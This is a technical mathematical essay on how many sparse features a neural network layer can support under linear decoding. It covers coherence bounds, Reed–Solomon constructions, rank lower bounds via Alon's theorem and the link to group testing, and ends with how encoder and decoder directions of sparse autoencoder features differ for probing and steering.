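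The error measure from data streaming is also more informative than a count of active features, because the error depends on the total strength of the other features, however many are active. A matrix with a coherence of 0.125 keeps errors within 0.5 whether four other features are active at full strength or 400 are active at a strength of 0.01.

Every linear decoder that works for k-sparse inputs has this advantage, whether or not B equals A. Any z with entries between −1 and 1 whose absolute values add up to at most k is a weighted average of k-sparse vectors with entries in the same range, even if z has a million nonzero entries. A linear decoder's error on z is the same weighted average of its errors on those vectors, so if every k-sparse input has errors below ε, z does too.

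Nonlinear decoders don't get this extension automatically. For the error measure above, Nelson and colleagues cite a lower bound on the order of 1/μ² rows that applies to every decoder, however complicated. With μ = ε/k this is k²/ε², far more than basis pursuit needs. Basis pursuit can use fewer rows because the k log(m/k) rule guarantees exact recovery only for sparse vectors, while the lower bound is for decoders that have to handle every vector z, including dense ones. A linear decoder can't take advantage of sparsity to save rows, so it needs enough for dense inputs even if it only has to handle all k-sparse ones.

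Basis pursuit's guarantee for approximately sparse inputs is weaker for individual features because it bounds only the length of the whole error vector, by a constant times S/√k, where S is the sum of the absolute values outside the k largest. Li and Nakos (2019), in *Deterministic Sparse Fourier Transform with an ℓ∞ Guarantee*, compare this with a guarantee that every single error is at most S/k, and describe the difference as "find all" versus "miss all". If k features have values slightly above S/k, they form a vector of length about S/√k, so a decoder could report all of them as absent and still roughly meet the bound on length. Missing even one would violate the bound of S/k on each error. Li and Nakos report that this stricter guarantee needs at least on the order of k² + k log m rows, again for any decoder.

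In *A nearly optimal and deterministic summary structure for update data streams*, Ganguly estimated frequencies with nearly perpendicular columns and the same readout Aᵀ before Nelson and colleagues presented as new the idea that any incoherent matrix will do. The matrix size he claimed, proportional to log m/μ, can't be right, because it would violate the Welch bound for small μ. He later published a proof that the problem requires on the order of 1/μ² rows.

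### Codes instead of coin flips

Incoherent matrices can come from sources other than random signs, and at the sizes considered here some of the others are better. *CR-precis*, by Ganguly and Majumder, describes an early alternative. It numbers the items and keeps several tables of counters, each with a different prime size. In each table, an item uses the counter given by the remainder when its number is divided by the table's size. Two items share a counter only if the difference between their numbers is divisible by that table's prime. Since the difference is limited in size, only a few of the primes can divide it, so any two items share few counters. The estimate for an item is the average of its counters, which is a linear readout.

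Nelson and colleagues describe the general recipe behind this and improve on it. The recipe divides the neurons into t blocks of q neurons each. Every feature uses exactly one neuron in each block, and its representation vector has the entry 1/√t at those t neurons and 0 everywhere else. These vectors have length 1, and the inner product of two of them is the fraction of blocks in which the two features use the same neuron. Interference therefore stays low if no two features share a neuron in many blocks. Error-correcting codes solve the same problem, since they are designed to provide many sequences that differ from one another in most positions.

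The best-suited code in their comparison is the Reed–Solomon code. Let q be a prime power, so that there is a finite system of q numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each feature has its own polynomial p, with coefficients from this system and degree at most r, and uses neuron number p(j) in block number j. Two features share a neuron only in blocks where the difference of their polynomials is zero. That difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most r, so it has at most r zeros. With t = q blocks, the coherence is therefore at most r/q.

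This recipe fits the running case well. With q = 64, there are 64 blocks of 64 neurons, or 4,096 neurons in total. A polynomial of degree at most 3 has four coefficients, so there are 64⁴ polynomials, enough for 16.8 million features. Each feature uses 64 neurons, and 262,144 features share each neuron. Any two features share at most three neurons, so the coherence is at most 3/64 (about 0.047). Ten active features can raise the reading of an absent one to at most 30/64, which is below 0.5, while eleven can raise it to 33/64. The layer can therefore handle ten active features out of a million with one matrix multiply, compared with four or five for random signs.

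Raising the degree of the polynomials allows more features, but fewer of them can be active at once. The table compares how many features the two constructions guarantee with 4,096 neurons and a tolerance of 0.5. The figures for random signs come from the pairwise formula.

| Active features k | Random signs | Reed–Solomon code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹¹¹ | 6 × 10⁵⁷ |
| 2 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 4 | 9 million | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
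| 6 | 1,200 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 13 | 17 million |
| 15 | 3 | 262,144 |

Random signs need fewer dimensions than the code here only when a single feature is active. This agrees with the general pattern that Nelson and colleagues found, although they state it only up to constants. Ignoring smaller terms, the code needs about (log m/log(k/ε))² · k²/ε² dimensions, and random signs need about log m · k²/ε². The code needs fewer when log(k/ε) is large compared with the square root of log m. For a given number of features m, this happens when many can be active or the tolerance ε is small. For a given k and ε, random signs need fewer once m is large enough.

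Li and Nakos summarize the row counts of both constructions as k² times the smaller of log m and (log m/log k)², for an error parameter μ = 1/k. They also give a deterministic procedure for choosing rows of the Fourier matrix that needs only about k² log m rows, as many as random signs need.

All of these results are about designed matrices, and there is no obvious reason why training would arrange a network's features like the values of polynomials. But the code shows that 4 is not the limit for a million features and 4,096 neurons. It improves only the logarithmic factor. For polynomials of a given degree, doubling k means doubling q to halve the coherence, and since the layer has q² neurons, it must still be four times as wide.

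## Can a better choice of matrices avoid the extra factor of k?

Random signs and the Reed–Solomon code both set B = A, which forces all the representation vectors to be nearly perpendicular to one another. But linear accessibility doesn't require B = A, so the factor of k² might come from that choice, and other probes might be able to read more features from a layer of the same size.

A small example makes this plausible. Suppose two features have the representation vectors a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.8, 0.6), whose inner product is 0.8. If B = A and only feature 1 is active, the reading for feature 2 is 0.8 instead of 0. The probes b₁ = (1, −4/3) and b₂ = (0, 5/3) eliminate this interference, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector and has an inner product of 1 with its own.

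A probe therefore has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but those vectors can lie close together. This layer has as many dimensions as features, but Garg and colleagues also construct layers with far more features than dimensions. In those layers, all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction, and a linear decoder still works.

The most obvious proof of a lower bound therefore doesn't work. If d is small enough, some feature's representation vector must have sizeable inner products, all of the same sign, with the vectors of k other features. Decoding with B = A then fails, but a different B might succeed.

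To prove a result that holds for every B, we have to consider both matrices together. Let M = BᵀA, an m × m matrix whose entry M_ij = ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ is the reading of feature i when feature j alone is active with value 1. A perfect decoder would make M the identity matrix, which has rank m. But M has rank at most d, because A and B each have d rows. Conversely, any m × m matrix of rank at most d can be written as BᵀA for some A and B with d rows. So the question is how close an m × m matrix of rank at most d can come to the identity.

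When only one feature is active at a time, this is a known problem, because the error is below ε exactly when every entry of M is within ε of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix. Alon, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *The Approximate Rank of a Matrix and its Algorithmic Applications*, call the smallest rank that can approximate a matrix this closely its ε-rank. For the identity with ε = 1/3, Malykhin (2024), in *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix*, gives a short volume argument that d dimensions allow at most 6^d features. A million features therefore need at least 8 dimensions, and 498 are enough by the random-sign bound that he also quotes. When several features are active, the errors in a row of M can add up, so each one has to be smaller.

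### A bound from the trace

The number of dimensions must grow like k², and a short proof of this gives explicit numbers. It is different from the proof by Garg and colleagues, which comes later. The short proof assumes that ε is below 1 (otherwise a decoder that always outputs zero is about as good as required) and uses only inputs in which every feature is 0 or 1.

Activate feature i alone. Its reading is M_ii, which must be within ε of 1, so M_ii > 1 − ε.

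When feature i is inactive and up to k others are active, the reading of feature i is the sum of the active features' entries in row i. This sum must stay below ε in absolute value whichever features are active, so the k largest positive entries for the other features sum to less than ε, and so do the absolute values of the k most negative entries.

Divide each row by its diagonal entry and call the result D. This does not change the rank. Every diagonal entry of D is 1, and the two sums in each row are now below

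ε′ = ε/(1 − ε).

Next, bound the squares of the off-diagonal entries in one row. Positive numbers that add up to less than ε′ have squares that add up to less than ε′², so the k largest positive and the k most negative entries together contribute less than 2ε′². Any other entry is no larger in absolute value than k entries that add up to less than ε′, so it is at most ε′/k. There are fewer than m of these. The squares of the off-diagonal entries in a row therefore add up to less than

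2ε′² + mε′²/k².

Last, we need the fact that for any m × m matrix D, the square of the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is at most the rank times the sum of the squares of all entries. For the proof, let Π be the orthogonal projection onto the space that the columns of D span. The projection leaves these columns unchanged, so ΠD = D. Since Π is symmetric, the trace of ΠD equals the inner product of Π and D, treated as lists of m² numbers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this inner product is at most the sum of the squared entries of Π times the sum of the squared entries of D. The first sum equals the rank of Π, which is also the rank of D.

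The trace of D is m, its rank is at most d, and its squares add up to less than m(1 + 2ε′² + mε′²/k²). Hence m² is at most d times this sum, and

d ≥ m / (1 + 2ε′² + mε′²/k²).

As m grows, the right-hand side approaches k²/ε′². With enough features, then, no choice of A and B avoids the factor of k².

For a tolerance of 0.5, ε′ is 1. With a million features, the formula requires about 4,046 dimensions at k = 64 and about 4,172 at k = 65, so a layer with 4,096 neurons cannot support linear decoding with more than 64 active features. In the same layer, basis pursuit can exactly recover any set of about 107 active features if the representation vectors are random. So at this size too, the linear decoder is weaker than the nonlinear one, even with the best possible matrices.

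The limit is lower if features can be negative as well as positive. Activate feature i at full strength together with k − 1 others, and choose the signs of the others so that their interference adds to whatever error M_ii already has. If M_ii misses 1 by δ, the absolute values of the k − 1 entries must add up to less than ε − δ. Dividing by M_ii, which is at least 1 − δ, leaves at most (ε − δ)/(1 − δ), and this is never more than ε. The rest of the argument goes through with ε in place of ε′ and k − 1 in place of k, and since the signs are now free, one group of extreme entries replaces the two:

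d ≥ m / (1 + ε² + mε²/(k − 1)²).

For 4,096 neurons and a million features, this rules out every k above 33. The Welch bound gave a limit of 32 for guarantees of the form kμ ≤ ε with B = A, so allowing other probes hardly raises the limit.

At k = 33, the formula puts no limit on the number of features, but at k = 34 it allows at most about 85,800 in 4,096 dimensions, and at k = 50 at most 8,927. The limit disappears once off-diagonal entries can be as large as 1/√d, which is 1/64 here and equals ε/(k − 1) at k = 33. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) states the corresponding result for symmetric matrices with ones on the diagonal. If all other entries are at most θ < 1/√d, the matrix can have at most d(1 − θ²)/(1 − dθ²) rows. This bound is not much more than d when θ is well below 1/√d, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 1/√d.

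However, once m is large, the trace argument gives about the same lower bound on the number of dimensions for a million features as for a billion, while every known construction needs more dimensions for a billion. To match the constructions, the lower bound must also include a factor of log m.

### Raising the entries to a power

The missing factor comes from a theorem of Noga Alon about matrices close to the identity. He first proved it in 2003, and Alon (2009), in *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank*, gives the proof again with applications in several fields. Take an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries at most θ in absolute value, where θ is at least 1/√n and below 1/2. Its rank is then at least

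c · log n / (θ² log(1/θ))

for some constant c > 0.

The proof raises every entry of the matrix to the same power p before applying the trace argument. The diagonal entries stay at 1, while the others shrink to at most θ^p, so the new matrix is much closer to the identity and must have a much higher rank. But a low original rank also limits the new rank. Each entry of a matrix of rank d is a sum of d products, with one factor depending on the row and the other on the column. Squaring the entry gives a sum over pairs of these products, and there are only d(d + 1)/2 different pairs, so the matrix of squares has at most that rank. In general, the matrix of p-th powers has rank at most the binomial coefficient C(d + p − 1, p).

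Take a million rows and θ = 0.125 as an example:

| Power p | Largest off-diagonal entry | Rank of the new matrix, at least | Rank d of the original, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 1/64 | 4,079 | 90 |
| 3 | 1/512 | about 207,700 | 107 |
| 4 | 1/4,096 | about 943,800 | 68 |

Cubing works best here. With fourth powers, the new matrix already has almost full rank, so shrinking the off-diagonal entries further gains little, while the number of possible products keeps growing.

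In general, a good choice is the power at which the off-diagonal entries reach about 1/√n, which is p = log n/(2 log(1/θ)). The trace argument then gives a rank of at least n/2. The binomial coefficient is at most (e(d + p)/p)^p, so

(e(d + p)/p)^p ≥ n/2.

Now take the p-th root. By the choice of p, n^(1/p) is 1/θ², so d/p must be at least a constant times 1/θ². Multiplying by p gives Alon's bound. The factor log n/log(1/θ) in the theorem is therefore, up to a constant, the power to which the entries have to be raised. (This sketch ignores the fact that p must be a whole number. Alon rounds p down and works with a smaller part of the matrix.)

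Alon states the trace bound for symmetric matrices and extends it to other matrices by averaging them with their transposes, which can double the rank. The projection argument above makes this step unnecessary.

### From one interfering pair to k interfering features

The diagonal entries of M are only known to exceed 1 − ε, so we divide each row by its diagonal entry before applying Alon's theorem. With θ set to ε/k before the division, the theorem implies that if d is too small, some off-diagonal entry of M must exceed ε/k in absolute value. The probe for some feature i then picks up more than ε/k of another feature j.

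One such pair does not make the decoder fail. The decoder fails only if about k features interfere with the same probe or a single entry has size ε. A proof that relies on a single entry of that size gives a lower bound of order log m, which does not depend on k.

Garg and colleagues get from one pair to k features by applying the theorem many times. Choose any r features and keep only their rows and columns of M. The resulting r × r matrix still has large diagonal entries, and its rank is still at most d. Let r = m/(4k + 1). If d is below

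α · (1 − ε)² k² log r / (ε² log((1 − ε)k/ε)),

where α is a constant from Alon's theorem, then every such submatrix has an off-diagonal entry larger than ε/k. With a million features and k = 10, for example, r is about 24,390, so any 24,390 of the features would include an interfering pair.

Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, gives a lower bound on the total number of interfering pairs. We represent each feature as a point and connect two points with a line if either feature's probe picks up more than ε/k of the other. Any r points then include two that are connected. By the theorem, the fewest lines that meet this condition come from splitting the m points into r − 1 groups of nearly equal size and connecting every pair within each group. This arrangement meets the condition because any r points must include two from the same group.

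Each group has slightly more than 4k + 1 members, so a feature here has lines to at least 4k others on average. Every other arrangement has at least as many lines, so its average is also at least 4k. For k = 10, that is an average of at least 40 lines per feature.

The factor of 4 covers two losses of a factor of 2 each. A line between features i and j guarantees only that at least one of M_ij and M_ji is large, so the average row of M contains at least 2k large off-diagonal entries, and some row i contains at least that many. At least k of the large entries in row i have the same sign. Take the input in which k of the corresponding features are 1 and all others are 0. Feature i is absent, but its reading is off by more than k · ε/k = ε, which contradicts the guarantee.

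So d cannot be as small as assumed, and for fixed ε it must be at least on the order of

(k²/log k) · log(m/k).

If feature values can be negative, the second loss is avoidable, because we can choose an input in which each interfering feature has the sign that makes the contributions add up instead of canceling. Garg and colleagues use only inputs made of zeros and ones, so their proof also covers features that are never negative.

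Malykhin had sketched the same combination of a rank bound and Turán's theorem in December 2024 for a different question: how many large entries a low-rank matrix must have if it approximates the identity. His main theorem, which uses another method, implies that if every entry of M is within 1/3 of the identity's and d is at most a fixed multiple of log m, then a fixed share of all m² entries must be at least a constant times 1/√d. A layer that narrow must therefore have interference between many pairs of features.

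### The conditions and a shorter route

The proof needs three conditions. First, the tolerance ε must be below 1. Second, ε must exceed √5 · k^(3/2)/√m, because Alon's theorem requires θ to be at least 1/√n and the submatrices have only m/(4k + 1) rows. For a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, this condition limits k to 36. Third, Alon's theorem requires θ to be below 1/2, which here means ε/k < (1 − ε)/2, so k must be at least 3 at a tolerance of 0.5. Garg and colleagues list only the second condition in their theorem. Shi and colleagues restate the result for a fixed ε below 1/2, k from 2 up to the order of log m, and sufficiently large m, which satisfies all three.

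Any such theorem must put an upper limit on k, because d never needs to exceed m, but k² log(m/k)/log k exceeds m when k is large enough.

The constant α is also unknown. Alon didn't try to optimize the constants in his theorem, so we can tell from the result of Garg and colleagues how fast d must grow, but not how many active features 4,096 neurons can support.

Explicit numbers are available by applying Alon's powers directly to the matrix D from the trace argument, without submatrices or Turán's theorem. In each row, the k − 1 largest off-diagonal entries add up to less than ε in absolute value, and all others are at most ε/(k − 1). The 2p-th powers of the largest entries then add up to less than ε^(2p), and the trace argument gives

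C(d + p − 1, p) ≥ m / (1 + ε^(2p) + m(ε/(k − 1))^(2p)).

With p = 1, this is the earlier bound. With a million features, ten of them active, and a tolerance of 0.5, p = 1 requires 324 dimensions and p = 2 requires 435. If p is about log m/(2 log(k/ε)), the number of dimensions must be at least on the order of

k² log m / (ε² log(k/ε)).

For fixed ε, this growth rate matches the one in Garg and colleagues' theorem, but it holds for k up to about ε√m, whereas their condition allows k only up to about the cube root of m. Turán's theorem isn't needed here, because if the k − 1 largest entries in a row have a limited sum, only a few entries in that row can be large.

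For the layer with 4,096 neurons, higher powers of the entries of M don't improve the limit on k. Squaring the entries gives a matrix whose rank can be as high as 8.4 million, which is no restriction when the matrix has only a million rows. So the best upper limit from these arguments is still 33. The Reed–Solomon code handles ten active features with the same number of neurons, so the largest k that a linear decoder can handle in this layer is between 10 and 33.

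### The remaining factor of log k

For fixed ε, random signs need on the order of k² log m dimensions, and the lower bound is smaller by a factor of log k. With ten active features, the natural logarithm of k is about 2.3, so the gap matters less in practice than the unknown constants. The gap comes from the factor log(1/θ) in Alon's theorem. Alon says the main open problem about his result is whether this factor can be removed when n is sufficiently large compared with 1/θ.

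Up to constants, that problem is the same as the gap for linear decoders. If log(1/θ) could be removed from Alon's theorem, the proof with Turán's theorem would give a lower bound of order k² log(m/k), which matches random signs when m is large enough compared with k. If instead matrices exist whose rank is as low as Alon's theorem allows, we can take one with θ slightly below ε/k and write it as BᵀA. The k interfering contributions then add up to less than ε, so this gives a linear decoder with only about k² log m/log k dimensions.

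The factor is necessary when θ is as small as 1/√n, because without it the theorem would require on the order of n log n dimensions, and the identity matrix has rank only n. In terms of k, this is the case where k is a fixed power of m, such as m^0.2. The ratio log m/log k is then constant, so the Reed–Solomon code needs only on the order of k² dimensions, which matches the lower bound. The factor of log k is therefore in doubt only when k is much smaller, for example on the order of log m, the range that interests Garg and colleagues.

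Replacing the power in the proof with a better polynomial does not remove log(1/θ) from the bound. The proof works with any polynomial that equals 1 at 1 and is small between −θ and θ. Alon identifies the best one of each degree, a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, which improves the bound by a factor of about 4 when θ is small and the degree is large.

Coding theory has the same gap. A binary code is a set of words of zeros and ones, all of length d. Alon calls it balanced, with parameter θ, if any two words differ in a fraction between (1 − θ)/2 and (1 + θ)/2 of their positions. If we replace each 0 by +1/√d and each 1 by −1/√d, two words that differ in a fraction h of their positions become vectors with inner product 1 − 2h, which is at most θ in absolute value. So a balanced code with m words is the same as a sign matrix with m columns and coherence at most θ. The coin-flip argument that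 produced such matrices is a version of the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, a classical guarantee that good codes exist.

Coding theorists measure a code by its rate, the binary logarithm of the number of codewords, divided by their length. According to *Explicit Almost-Optimal ε-Balanced Codes via Free Expander Walks* (2026), the Gilbert–Varshamov bound guarantees a rate of order θ², and a 1977 bound by McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and Welch shows that this is the best possible up to a factor of log(1/θ). With θ = ε/k, that is the factor of log k. Alon derives the same limit on balanced codes from his rank theorem and notes that, for fixed θ and long codes, it also follows from the 1977 bound, which has a completely different proof.

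This suggests that the gap for linear decoders will be hard to close by raising the lower bound. Removing log(1/θ) from Alon's theorem would also show that no balanced code has a rate above the order of θ², which would improve on the 1977 bound. Coding theory could lower the upper bound, since any balanced code with a higher rate than the Gilbert–Varshamov bound guarantees would give a linear decoder with fewer dimensions. But a proof that no such codes exist would not settle the question for decoders, because it would cover only matrices of signs with B = A, while a decoder can use any real numbers and two different matrices.

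Much of the work on explicit codes aims only to match random codes. According to the same paper, an early construction from random walks on graphs had a rate of order θ⁴, which would correspond to k⁴ log m dimensions for fixed ε. In 2017, Ta-Shma raised the rate to θ^(2+o(1)), close to that of random codes. The 2026 paper reaches a similar rate with a simpler construction.

### The same formula in group testing

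Group testing has almost the same pair of bounds. The task is to find up to k defective items among m by testing groups of items. A test is positive if its group contains at least one defective item. The plan is a matrix of zeros and ones with a row for each test and a column for each item. The matrix is *k-disjunct* if, for any item and any k others, some test includes the item but none of the k others. A simple decoder can then examine each item separately and call it defective if all of its tests are positive.

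*Almost Separable Matrices* (2014) gives the known bounds. Kautz and Singleton showed that a k-disjunct matrix needs at most on the order of k² log m tests, and Dyachkov and Rykov showed that it needs at least on the order of k² log m/log k. The number of tests therefore can't be much lower than k² log m, although counting the possible sets of defective items gives a lower bound of only about k log(m/k). *Applications of Derandomization Theory in Coding* (2011) describes the difference as a factor of about k, the same factor that separates linear from nonlinear decoding.

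The constructions are related too. According to a standard condition given in *Sparse Combinatorial Group Testing* (2017), a matrix is k-disjunct if k times the largest number of tests that two items share is smaller than the smallest number of tests for any item. If every item is in the same number of tests and we rescale the columns to length 1, this condition becomes kμ < 1, where μ is the coherence. A linear decoder with B = A is guaranteed to work if kμ ≤ ε, so the two conditions differ only in the tolerance.

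Kautz and Singleton also built disjunct matrices from Reed–Solomon codes, so the code from the previous section can serve as a testing plan. If its nonzero entries are replaced with ones, each item is in 64 tests and shares at most three of them with any other item. The 4,096 tests are therefore enough to identify up to 21 defective items, since 3 × 21 = 63 is less than 64. That is about twice the ten active features a linear decoder can handle with the same code, because a false reading only has to stay below 1 instead of 0.5.

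However, the factor of k² has different causes in the two problems. A group test shows only whether the group contains a defective item, so a second defective item doesn't change the result. If k defective items already make every test that includes another item positive, the results are the same whether or not that item is defective, and no decoder can tell. *Construction of Almost Disjunct Matrices for Group Testing* (2011) notes that any plan that identifies every set of up to k defective items must be (k − 1)-disjunct. A better decoder therefore can't avoid the factor of k² in group testing. Activations are sums, so an additional feature normally changes them even when many others are active. Basis pursuit can use that change to identify the feature, but one fixed matrix can't separate it from the interference on every input unless the layer has close to k² log m dimensions.

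## Must a feature be read along the direction in which it is stored?

Separate probes can't remove the factor of k², but they can point in very different directions from the representation vectors. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors lie in a plane and are not perpendicular. A linear decoder still reads both features without error.

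For example, let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. A text that is about a cat (value 1) and mildly happy (value 0.5) has the activations

x = a_cat + 0.5 · a_happy = (1.3, 0.4).

Reading along the representation vectors gives 1.3 for cat and 1.1 for happy. The probes b_cat = (1, −0.75) and b_happy = (0, 1.25) give the correct values, 1 and 0.5. As in the earlier example with two features, each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector. The two probes don't have to be perpendicular to each other, and neither has to point along its own representation vector. The angle between a_cat and b_cat is 37 degrees, so their cosine (the inner product divided by the product of their lengths) is 0.8.

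A probe that points away from its representation vector has to be longer, because their inner product must still be 1. Here b_cat has length 1.25, but it would have length 7.1 if a_cat and a_happy had a cosine of 0.99. Longer probes pick up more of any noise in the activations. According to a formula from Shi and colleagues, noise of equal variance in every direction increases the expected squared error by that variance times the squared length of the probe. A probe of length 7.1 therefore picks up about 50 times as much noise variance as one of length 1.

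### A million features in almost the same direction

Garg and colleagues' Proposition 9 extends the example to far more features than dimensions. Take m + 2 nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, called c₁, …, c_m, a\* and b\*, and set

a_i = c_i + λa\* and b_i = c_i + λb\*.

All the representation vectors now share the component λa\*, and all the probes share the component λb\*. With λ = 3, each vector has a squared length of about 1 + 9 = 10. A feature's representation vector and its probe share only c_i, so their inner product is about 1 and their cosine about 0.1. The representation vectors of two different features share 3a\*, so their inner product is about 9 and their cosine about 0.9. The same is true of two different probes, which share 3b\*.

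The decoder still works, because its readings depend only on inner products between probes and representation vectors:

⟨b_i, a_j⟩ = ⟨c_i, c_j⟩ + λ⟨c_i, a\*⟩ + λ⟨b\*, c_j⟩ + λ²⟨b\*, a\*⟩.

If μ is the coherence of the m + 2 vectors, each inner product on the right is at most μ in absolute value, except ⟨c_i, c_i⟩, which is 1. One active feature therefore changes the reading of another by at most (1 + λ)²μ, and the total error for k active features is at most k(1 + λ)²μ. To keep this below ε, μ has to be (1 + λ)² times smaller than when B = A. Since the number of dimensions grows like 1/μ², the proof needs (1 + λ)⁴ times as many, which is 256 times as many for λ = 3. (Where the proof sets μ, it has 1 + λ² instead of (1 + λ)², but the final formula has the correct power.)

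The number of neurons still grows as k² log m, but the constant is very large. For a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives about 56,600 neurons even if only one feature is active at a time.

We can avoid this factor by making a\* and b\* exactly perpendicular to each other and to all the c's. The last three terms of the formula are then zero, so every reading is the same as if the c's were both the representation vectors and the probes. Two extra neurons are always enough for this, one for a\* and one for b\*.

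The Reed–Solomon code doesn't need the two additional neurons. Each of its vectors has one entry of 1/8 in each of 64 blocks of neurons, and zeros elsewhere. A vector is perpendicular to all of them if it has the same positive value throughout one block, the negative of that value throughout another, and zeros elsewhere. We can therefore use one pair of blocks for a\* and another for b\*. The layer with 4,096 neurons can still handle ten active features out of a million, although any two representation vectors now have a cosine of at least 0.9 and each probe has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own representation vector.

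In this layer, the activations are

x = Σ z_i c_i + λ(Σ z_i)a\*.

The component along a\* contains only the sum of all feature values, and no probe responds to it. If we instead used the representation vectors as probes, rescaled so that each probe reads 1 when its feature is active alone, a single active feature would make the probe for every absent feature read at least 0.9.

### What the lengths rule out

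Proposition 9 shows that such arrangements exist, and says nothing about whether training produces them. They do need long vectors, though, and Proposition 11 limits what is possible with short ones. Suppose that every representation vector and every probe has length at most γ, where γ is at least 1, and that the decoder's errors stay below ε. Garg and colleagues prove that

- a feature's own two vectors have a cosine of at least (1 − ε)/γ²;
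- the representation vectors of two different features have a cosine of at most εγ²/(1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴), and so do their probes.

The lower bound on the cosine follows from the accuracy requirement. When feature i is active alone with value 1, its reading ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ must exceed 1 − ε. The product of the lengths of b_i and a_i is at most γ², so the cosine of the angle between them must exceed (1 − ε)/γ².

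Different features must also point in different directions. Suppose ε = 0.1 and γ = 1. The cosine of a_i and b_i is at least 0.9, so the angle between them is at most 26 degrees. The vector a_j of another feature has an inner product of less than 0.1 with b_i. No vector can be shorter than 0.9, because its feature would then read below 0.9. The cosine of a_j and b_i is therefore at most 0.1/0.81, and the angle between them is at least 82 degrees. So a_i and a_j must be at least 56 degrees apart. The formula, which comes from a slightly different calculation, gives a maximum cosine of about 0.55.

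As ε approaches 0 with γ = 1, the two directions of each feature coincide and different features become perpendicular, which is the usual picture of one direction per feature. This picture depends heavily on both conditions. At the tolerance of 0.5 in the running case, a feature's two vectors only need a cosine of at least 0.5, and the upper bound for different features exceeds 1, so that bound rules out nothing. With ε = 0.1 but lengths up to √10, as in the construction with λ = 3, a feature's two vectors only need a cosine of at least 0.09.

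### Average error favours shorter probes

A linear decoder is *tied* if B = A and *untied* if the probes can differ from the representation vectors. For uncorrelated feature values with mean zero and equal variance, we have already seen that both kinds leave a large total squared error. Per unit of variance, and with representation vectors of length 1, Shi and colleagues' lower bounds are

- m(m − d)/d for the tied decoder;
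- m − d for any untied decoder.

Both bounds are exact if the representation vectors form a *tight frame*, which means that AAᵀ is m/d times the identity matrix. With a million features and 4,096 neurons, the tied decoder's error is then 244 times that of the best untied decoder.

For a tight frame, the best untied decoder is (d/m)Aᵀ. Its probes point exactly along the representation vectors and are 244 times shorter, so the above is not a strong reason to read features along different directions. When one feature is active with value 1, this decoder reads it as 0.004, so it fails the uniform guarantee with a tolerance of 0.5 even at k = 1.

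An example with four active features, chosen at random and each randomly set to 1 or −1, shows why the two measures disagree. The squared errors of Aᵀ add up to about 973 on average, but they are spread over a million features, so a typical error is only about 0.03. If the frame's coherence is below 0.125, no error reaches 0.5. The squared errors of the shortened decoder add up to just under 4, but nearly all of that comes from the four active features, which it reads as close to zero.

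So the average rewards a decoder for answering close to zero, because nearly all features are absent on any given input. The uniform guarantee limits the error of each feature separately, so a decoder can't make up for missing the active features by being more accurate on the absent ones. (For the three vectors in the plane, d/m is 2/3, and shortening the probes by this factor reduced the largest error as well. With a million features, the factor is far too small for that.)

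### Encoder and decoder directions

An SAE's probes (its encoder weights) usually differ from its representation vectors (its decoder weights). Garg and colleagues say this has led to confusion about which are the "true" feature vectors. Both sets of vectors can be right, because a feature has one direction for reading and another for storage.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat an SAE feature as a pair of vectors, one from the encoder and one from the decoder. In publicly available SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between the two averaged about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. For Llama-3.1-8B it was much lower throughout. In early layers of the Llama model, many encoder vectors matched a coherent group of input words, while almost no decoder vectors matched a coherent group of output words. In late layers the pattern was reversed. Looking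 at only one of the two vectors would therefore miss what many of these features do.

The cosines also depend on how researchers train the SAE, so they don't measure the language model alone. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes initializing the decoder as a copy of the encoder, which may account for some of the similarity. The same paper notes that if the decoder vectors have a fixed length of 1, a penalty on large weights affects only the encoder. By the reasoning behind Proposition 11, this penalty should push the two directions together, since a short probe can give a full-strength reading only if it points along its representation vector. Some older autoencoders used the same weights for encoding and decoding, which *Switched linear encoding with rectified linear autoencoders* (2013) describes as an implicit constraint that makes the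 learned directions perpendicular. Such an autoencoder could not read "cat" and "happy" correctly in the example above.

The difference matters most when researchers *steer* a model, which means adding a vector to its activations to change its output. In the plane, adding a_cat raises the cat value by 1 and leaves happy unchanged, while adding enough of b_cat to raise cat by 1 also lowers happy by 0.6. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) makes the general point that a probe is a function of the activations and can validly be added to them as a displacement only under special geometric conditions.

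Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three language models. They constructed a range of directions between the *mean difference* (the average activation vector for texts with a feature minus the average for texts without it) and a probe that corrects for other variation in the activations. For truthfulness and sentiment, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and feature, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. But for sentiment, a direction in between had a 27–56% stronger steering effect than the mean difference, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for probing and steering.

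If other features are equally common in both groups of texts, the mean difference points along the representation vector. If texts about cats also tend to be happier, the mean difference includes some of a_happy. A probe trained to separate the groups can miss the representation vector even when the other features are balanced. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) gives the example of statements that vary independently in truth and in a second feature whose representation vector is not perpendicular to that of truth. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit probes, then tilts the probe away from the direction that represents truth. The tilt removes interference from the second feature, which helps us read whether a statement is true but makes the probe a poor guide to where the model stores truth.

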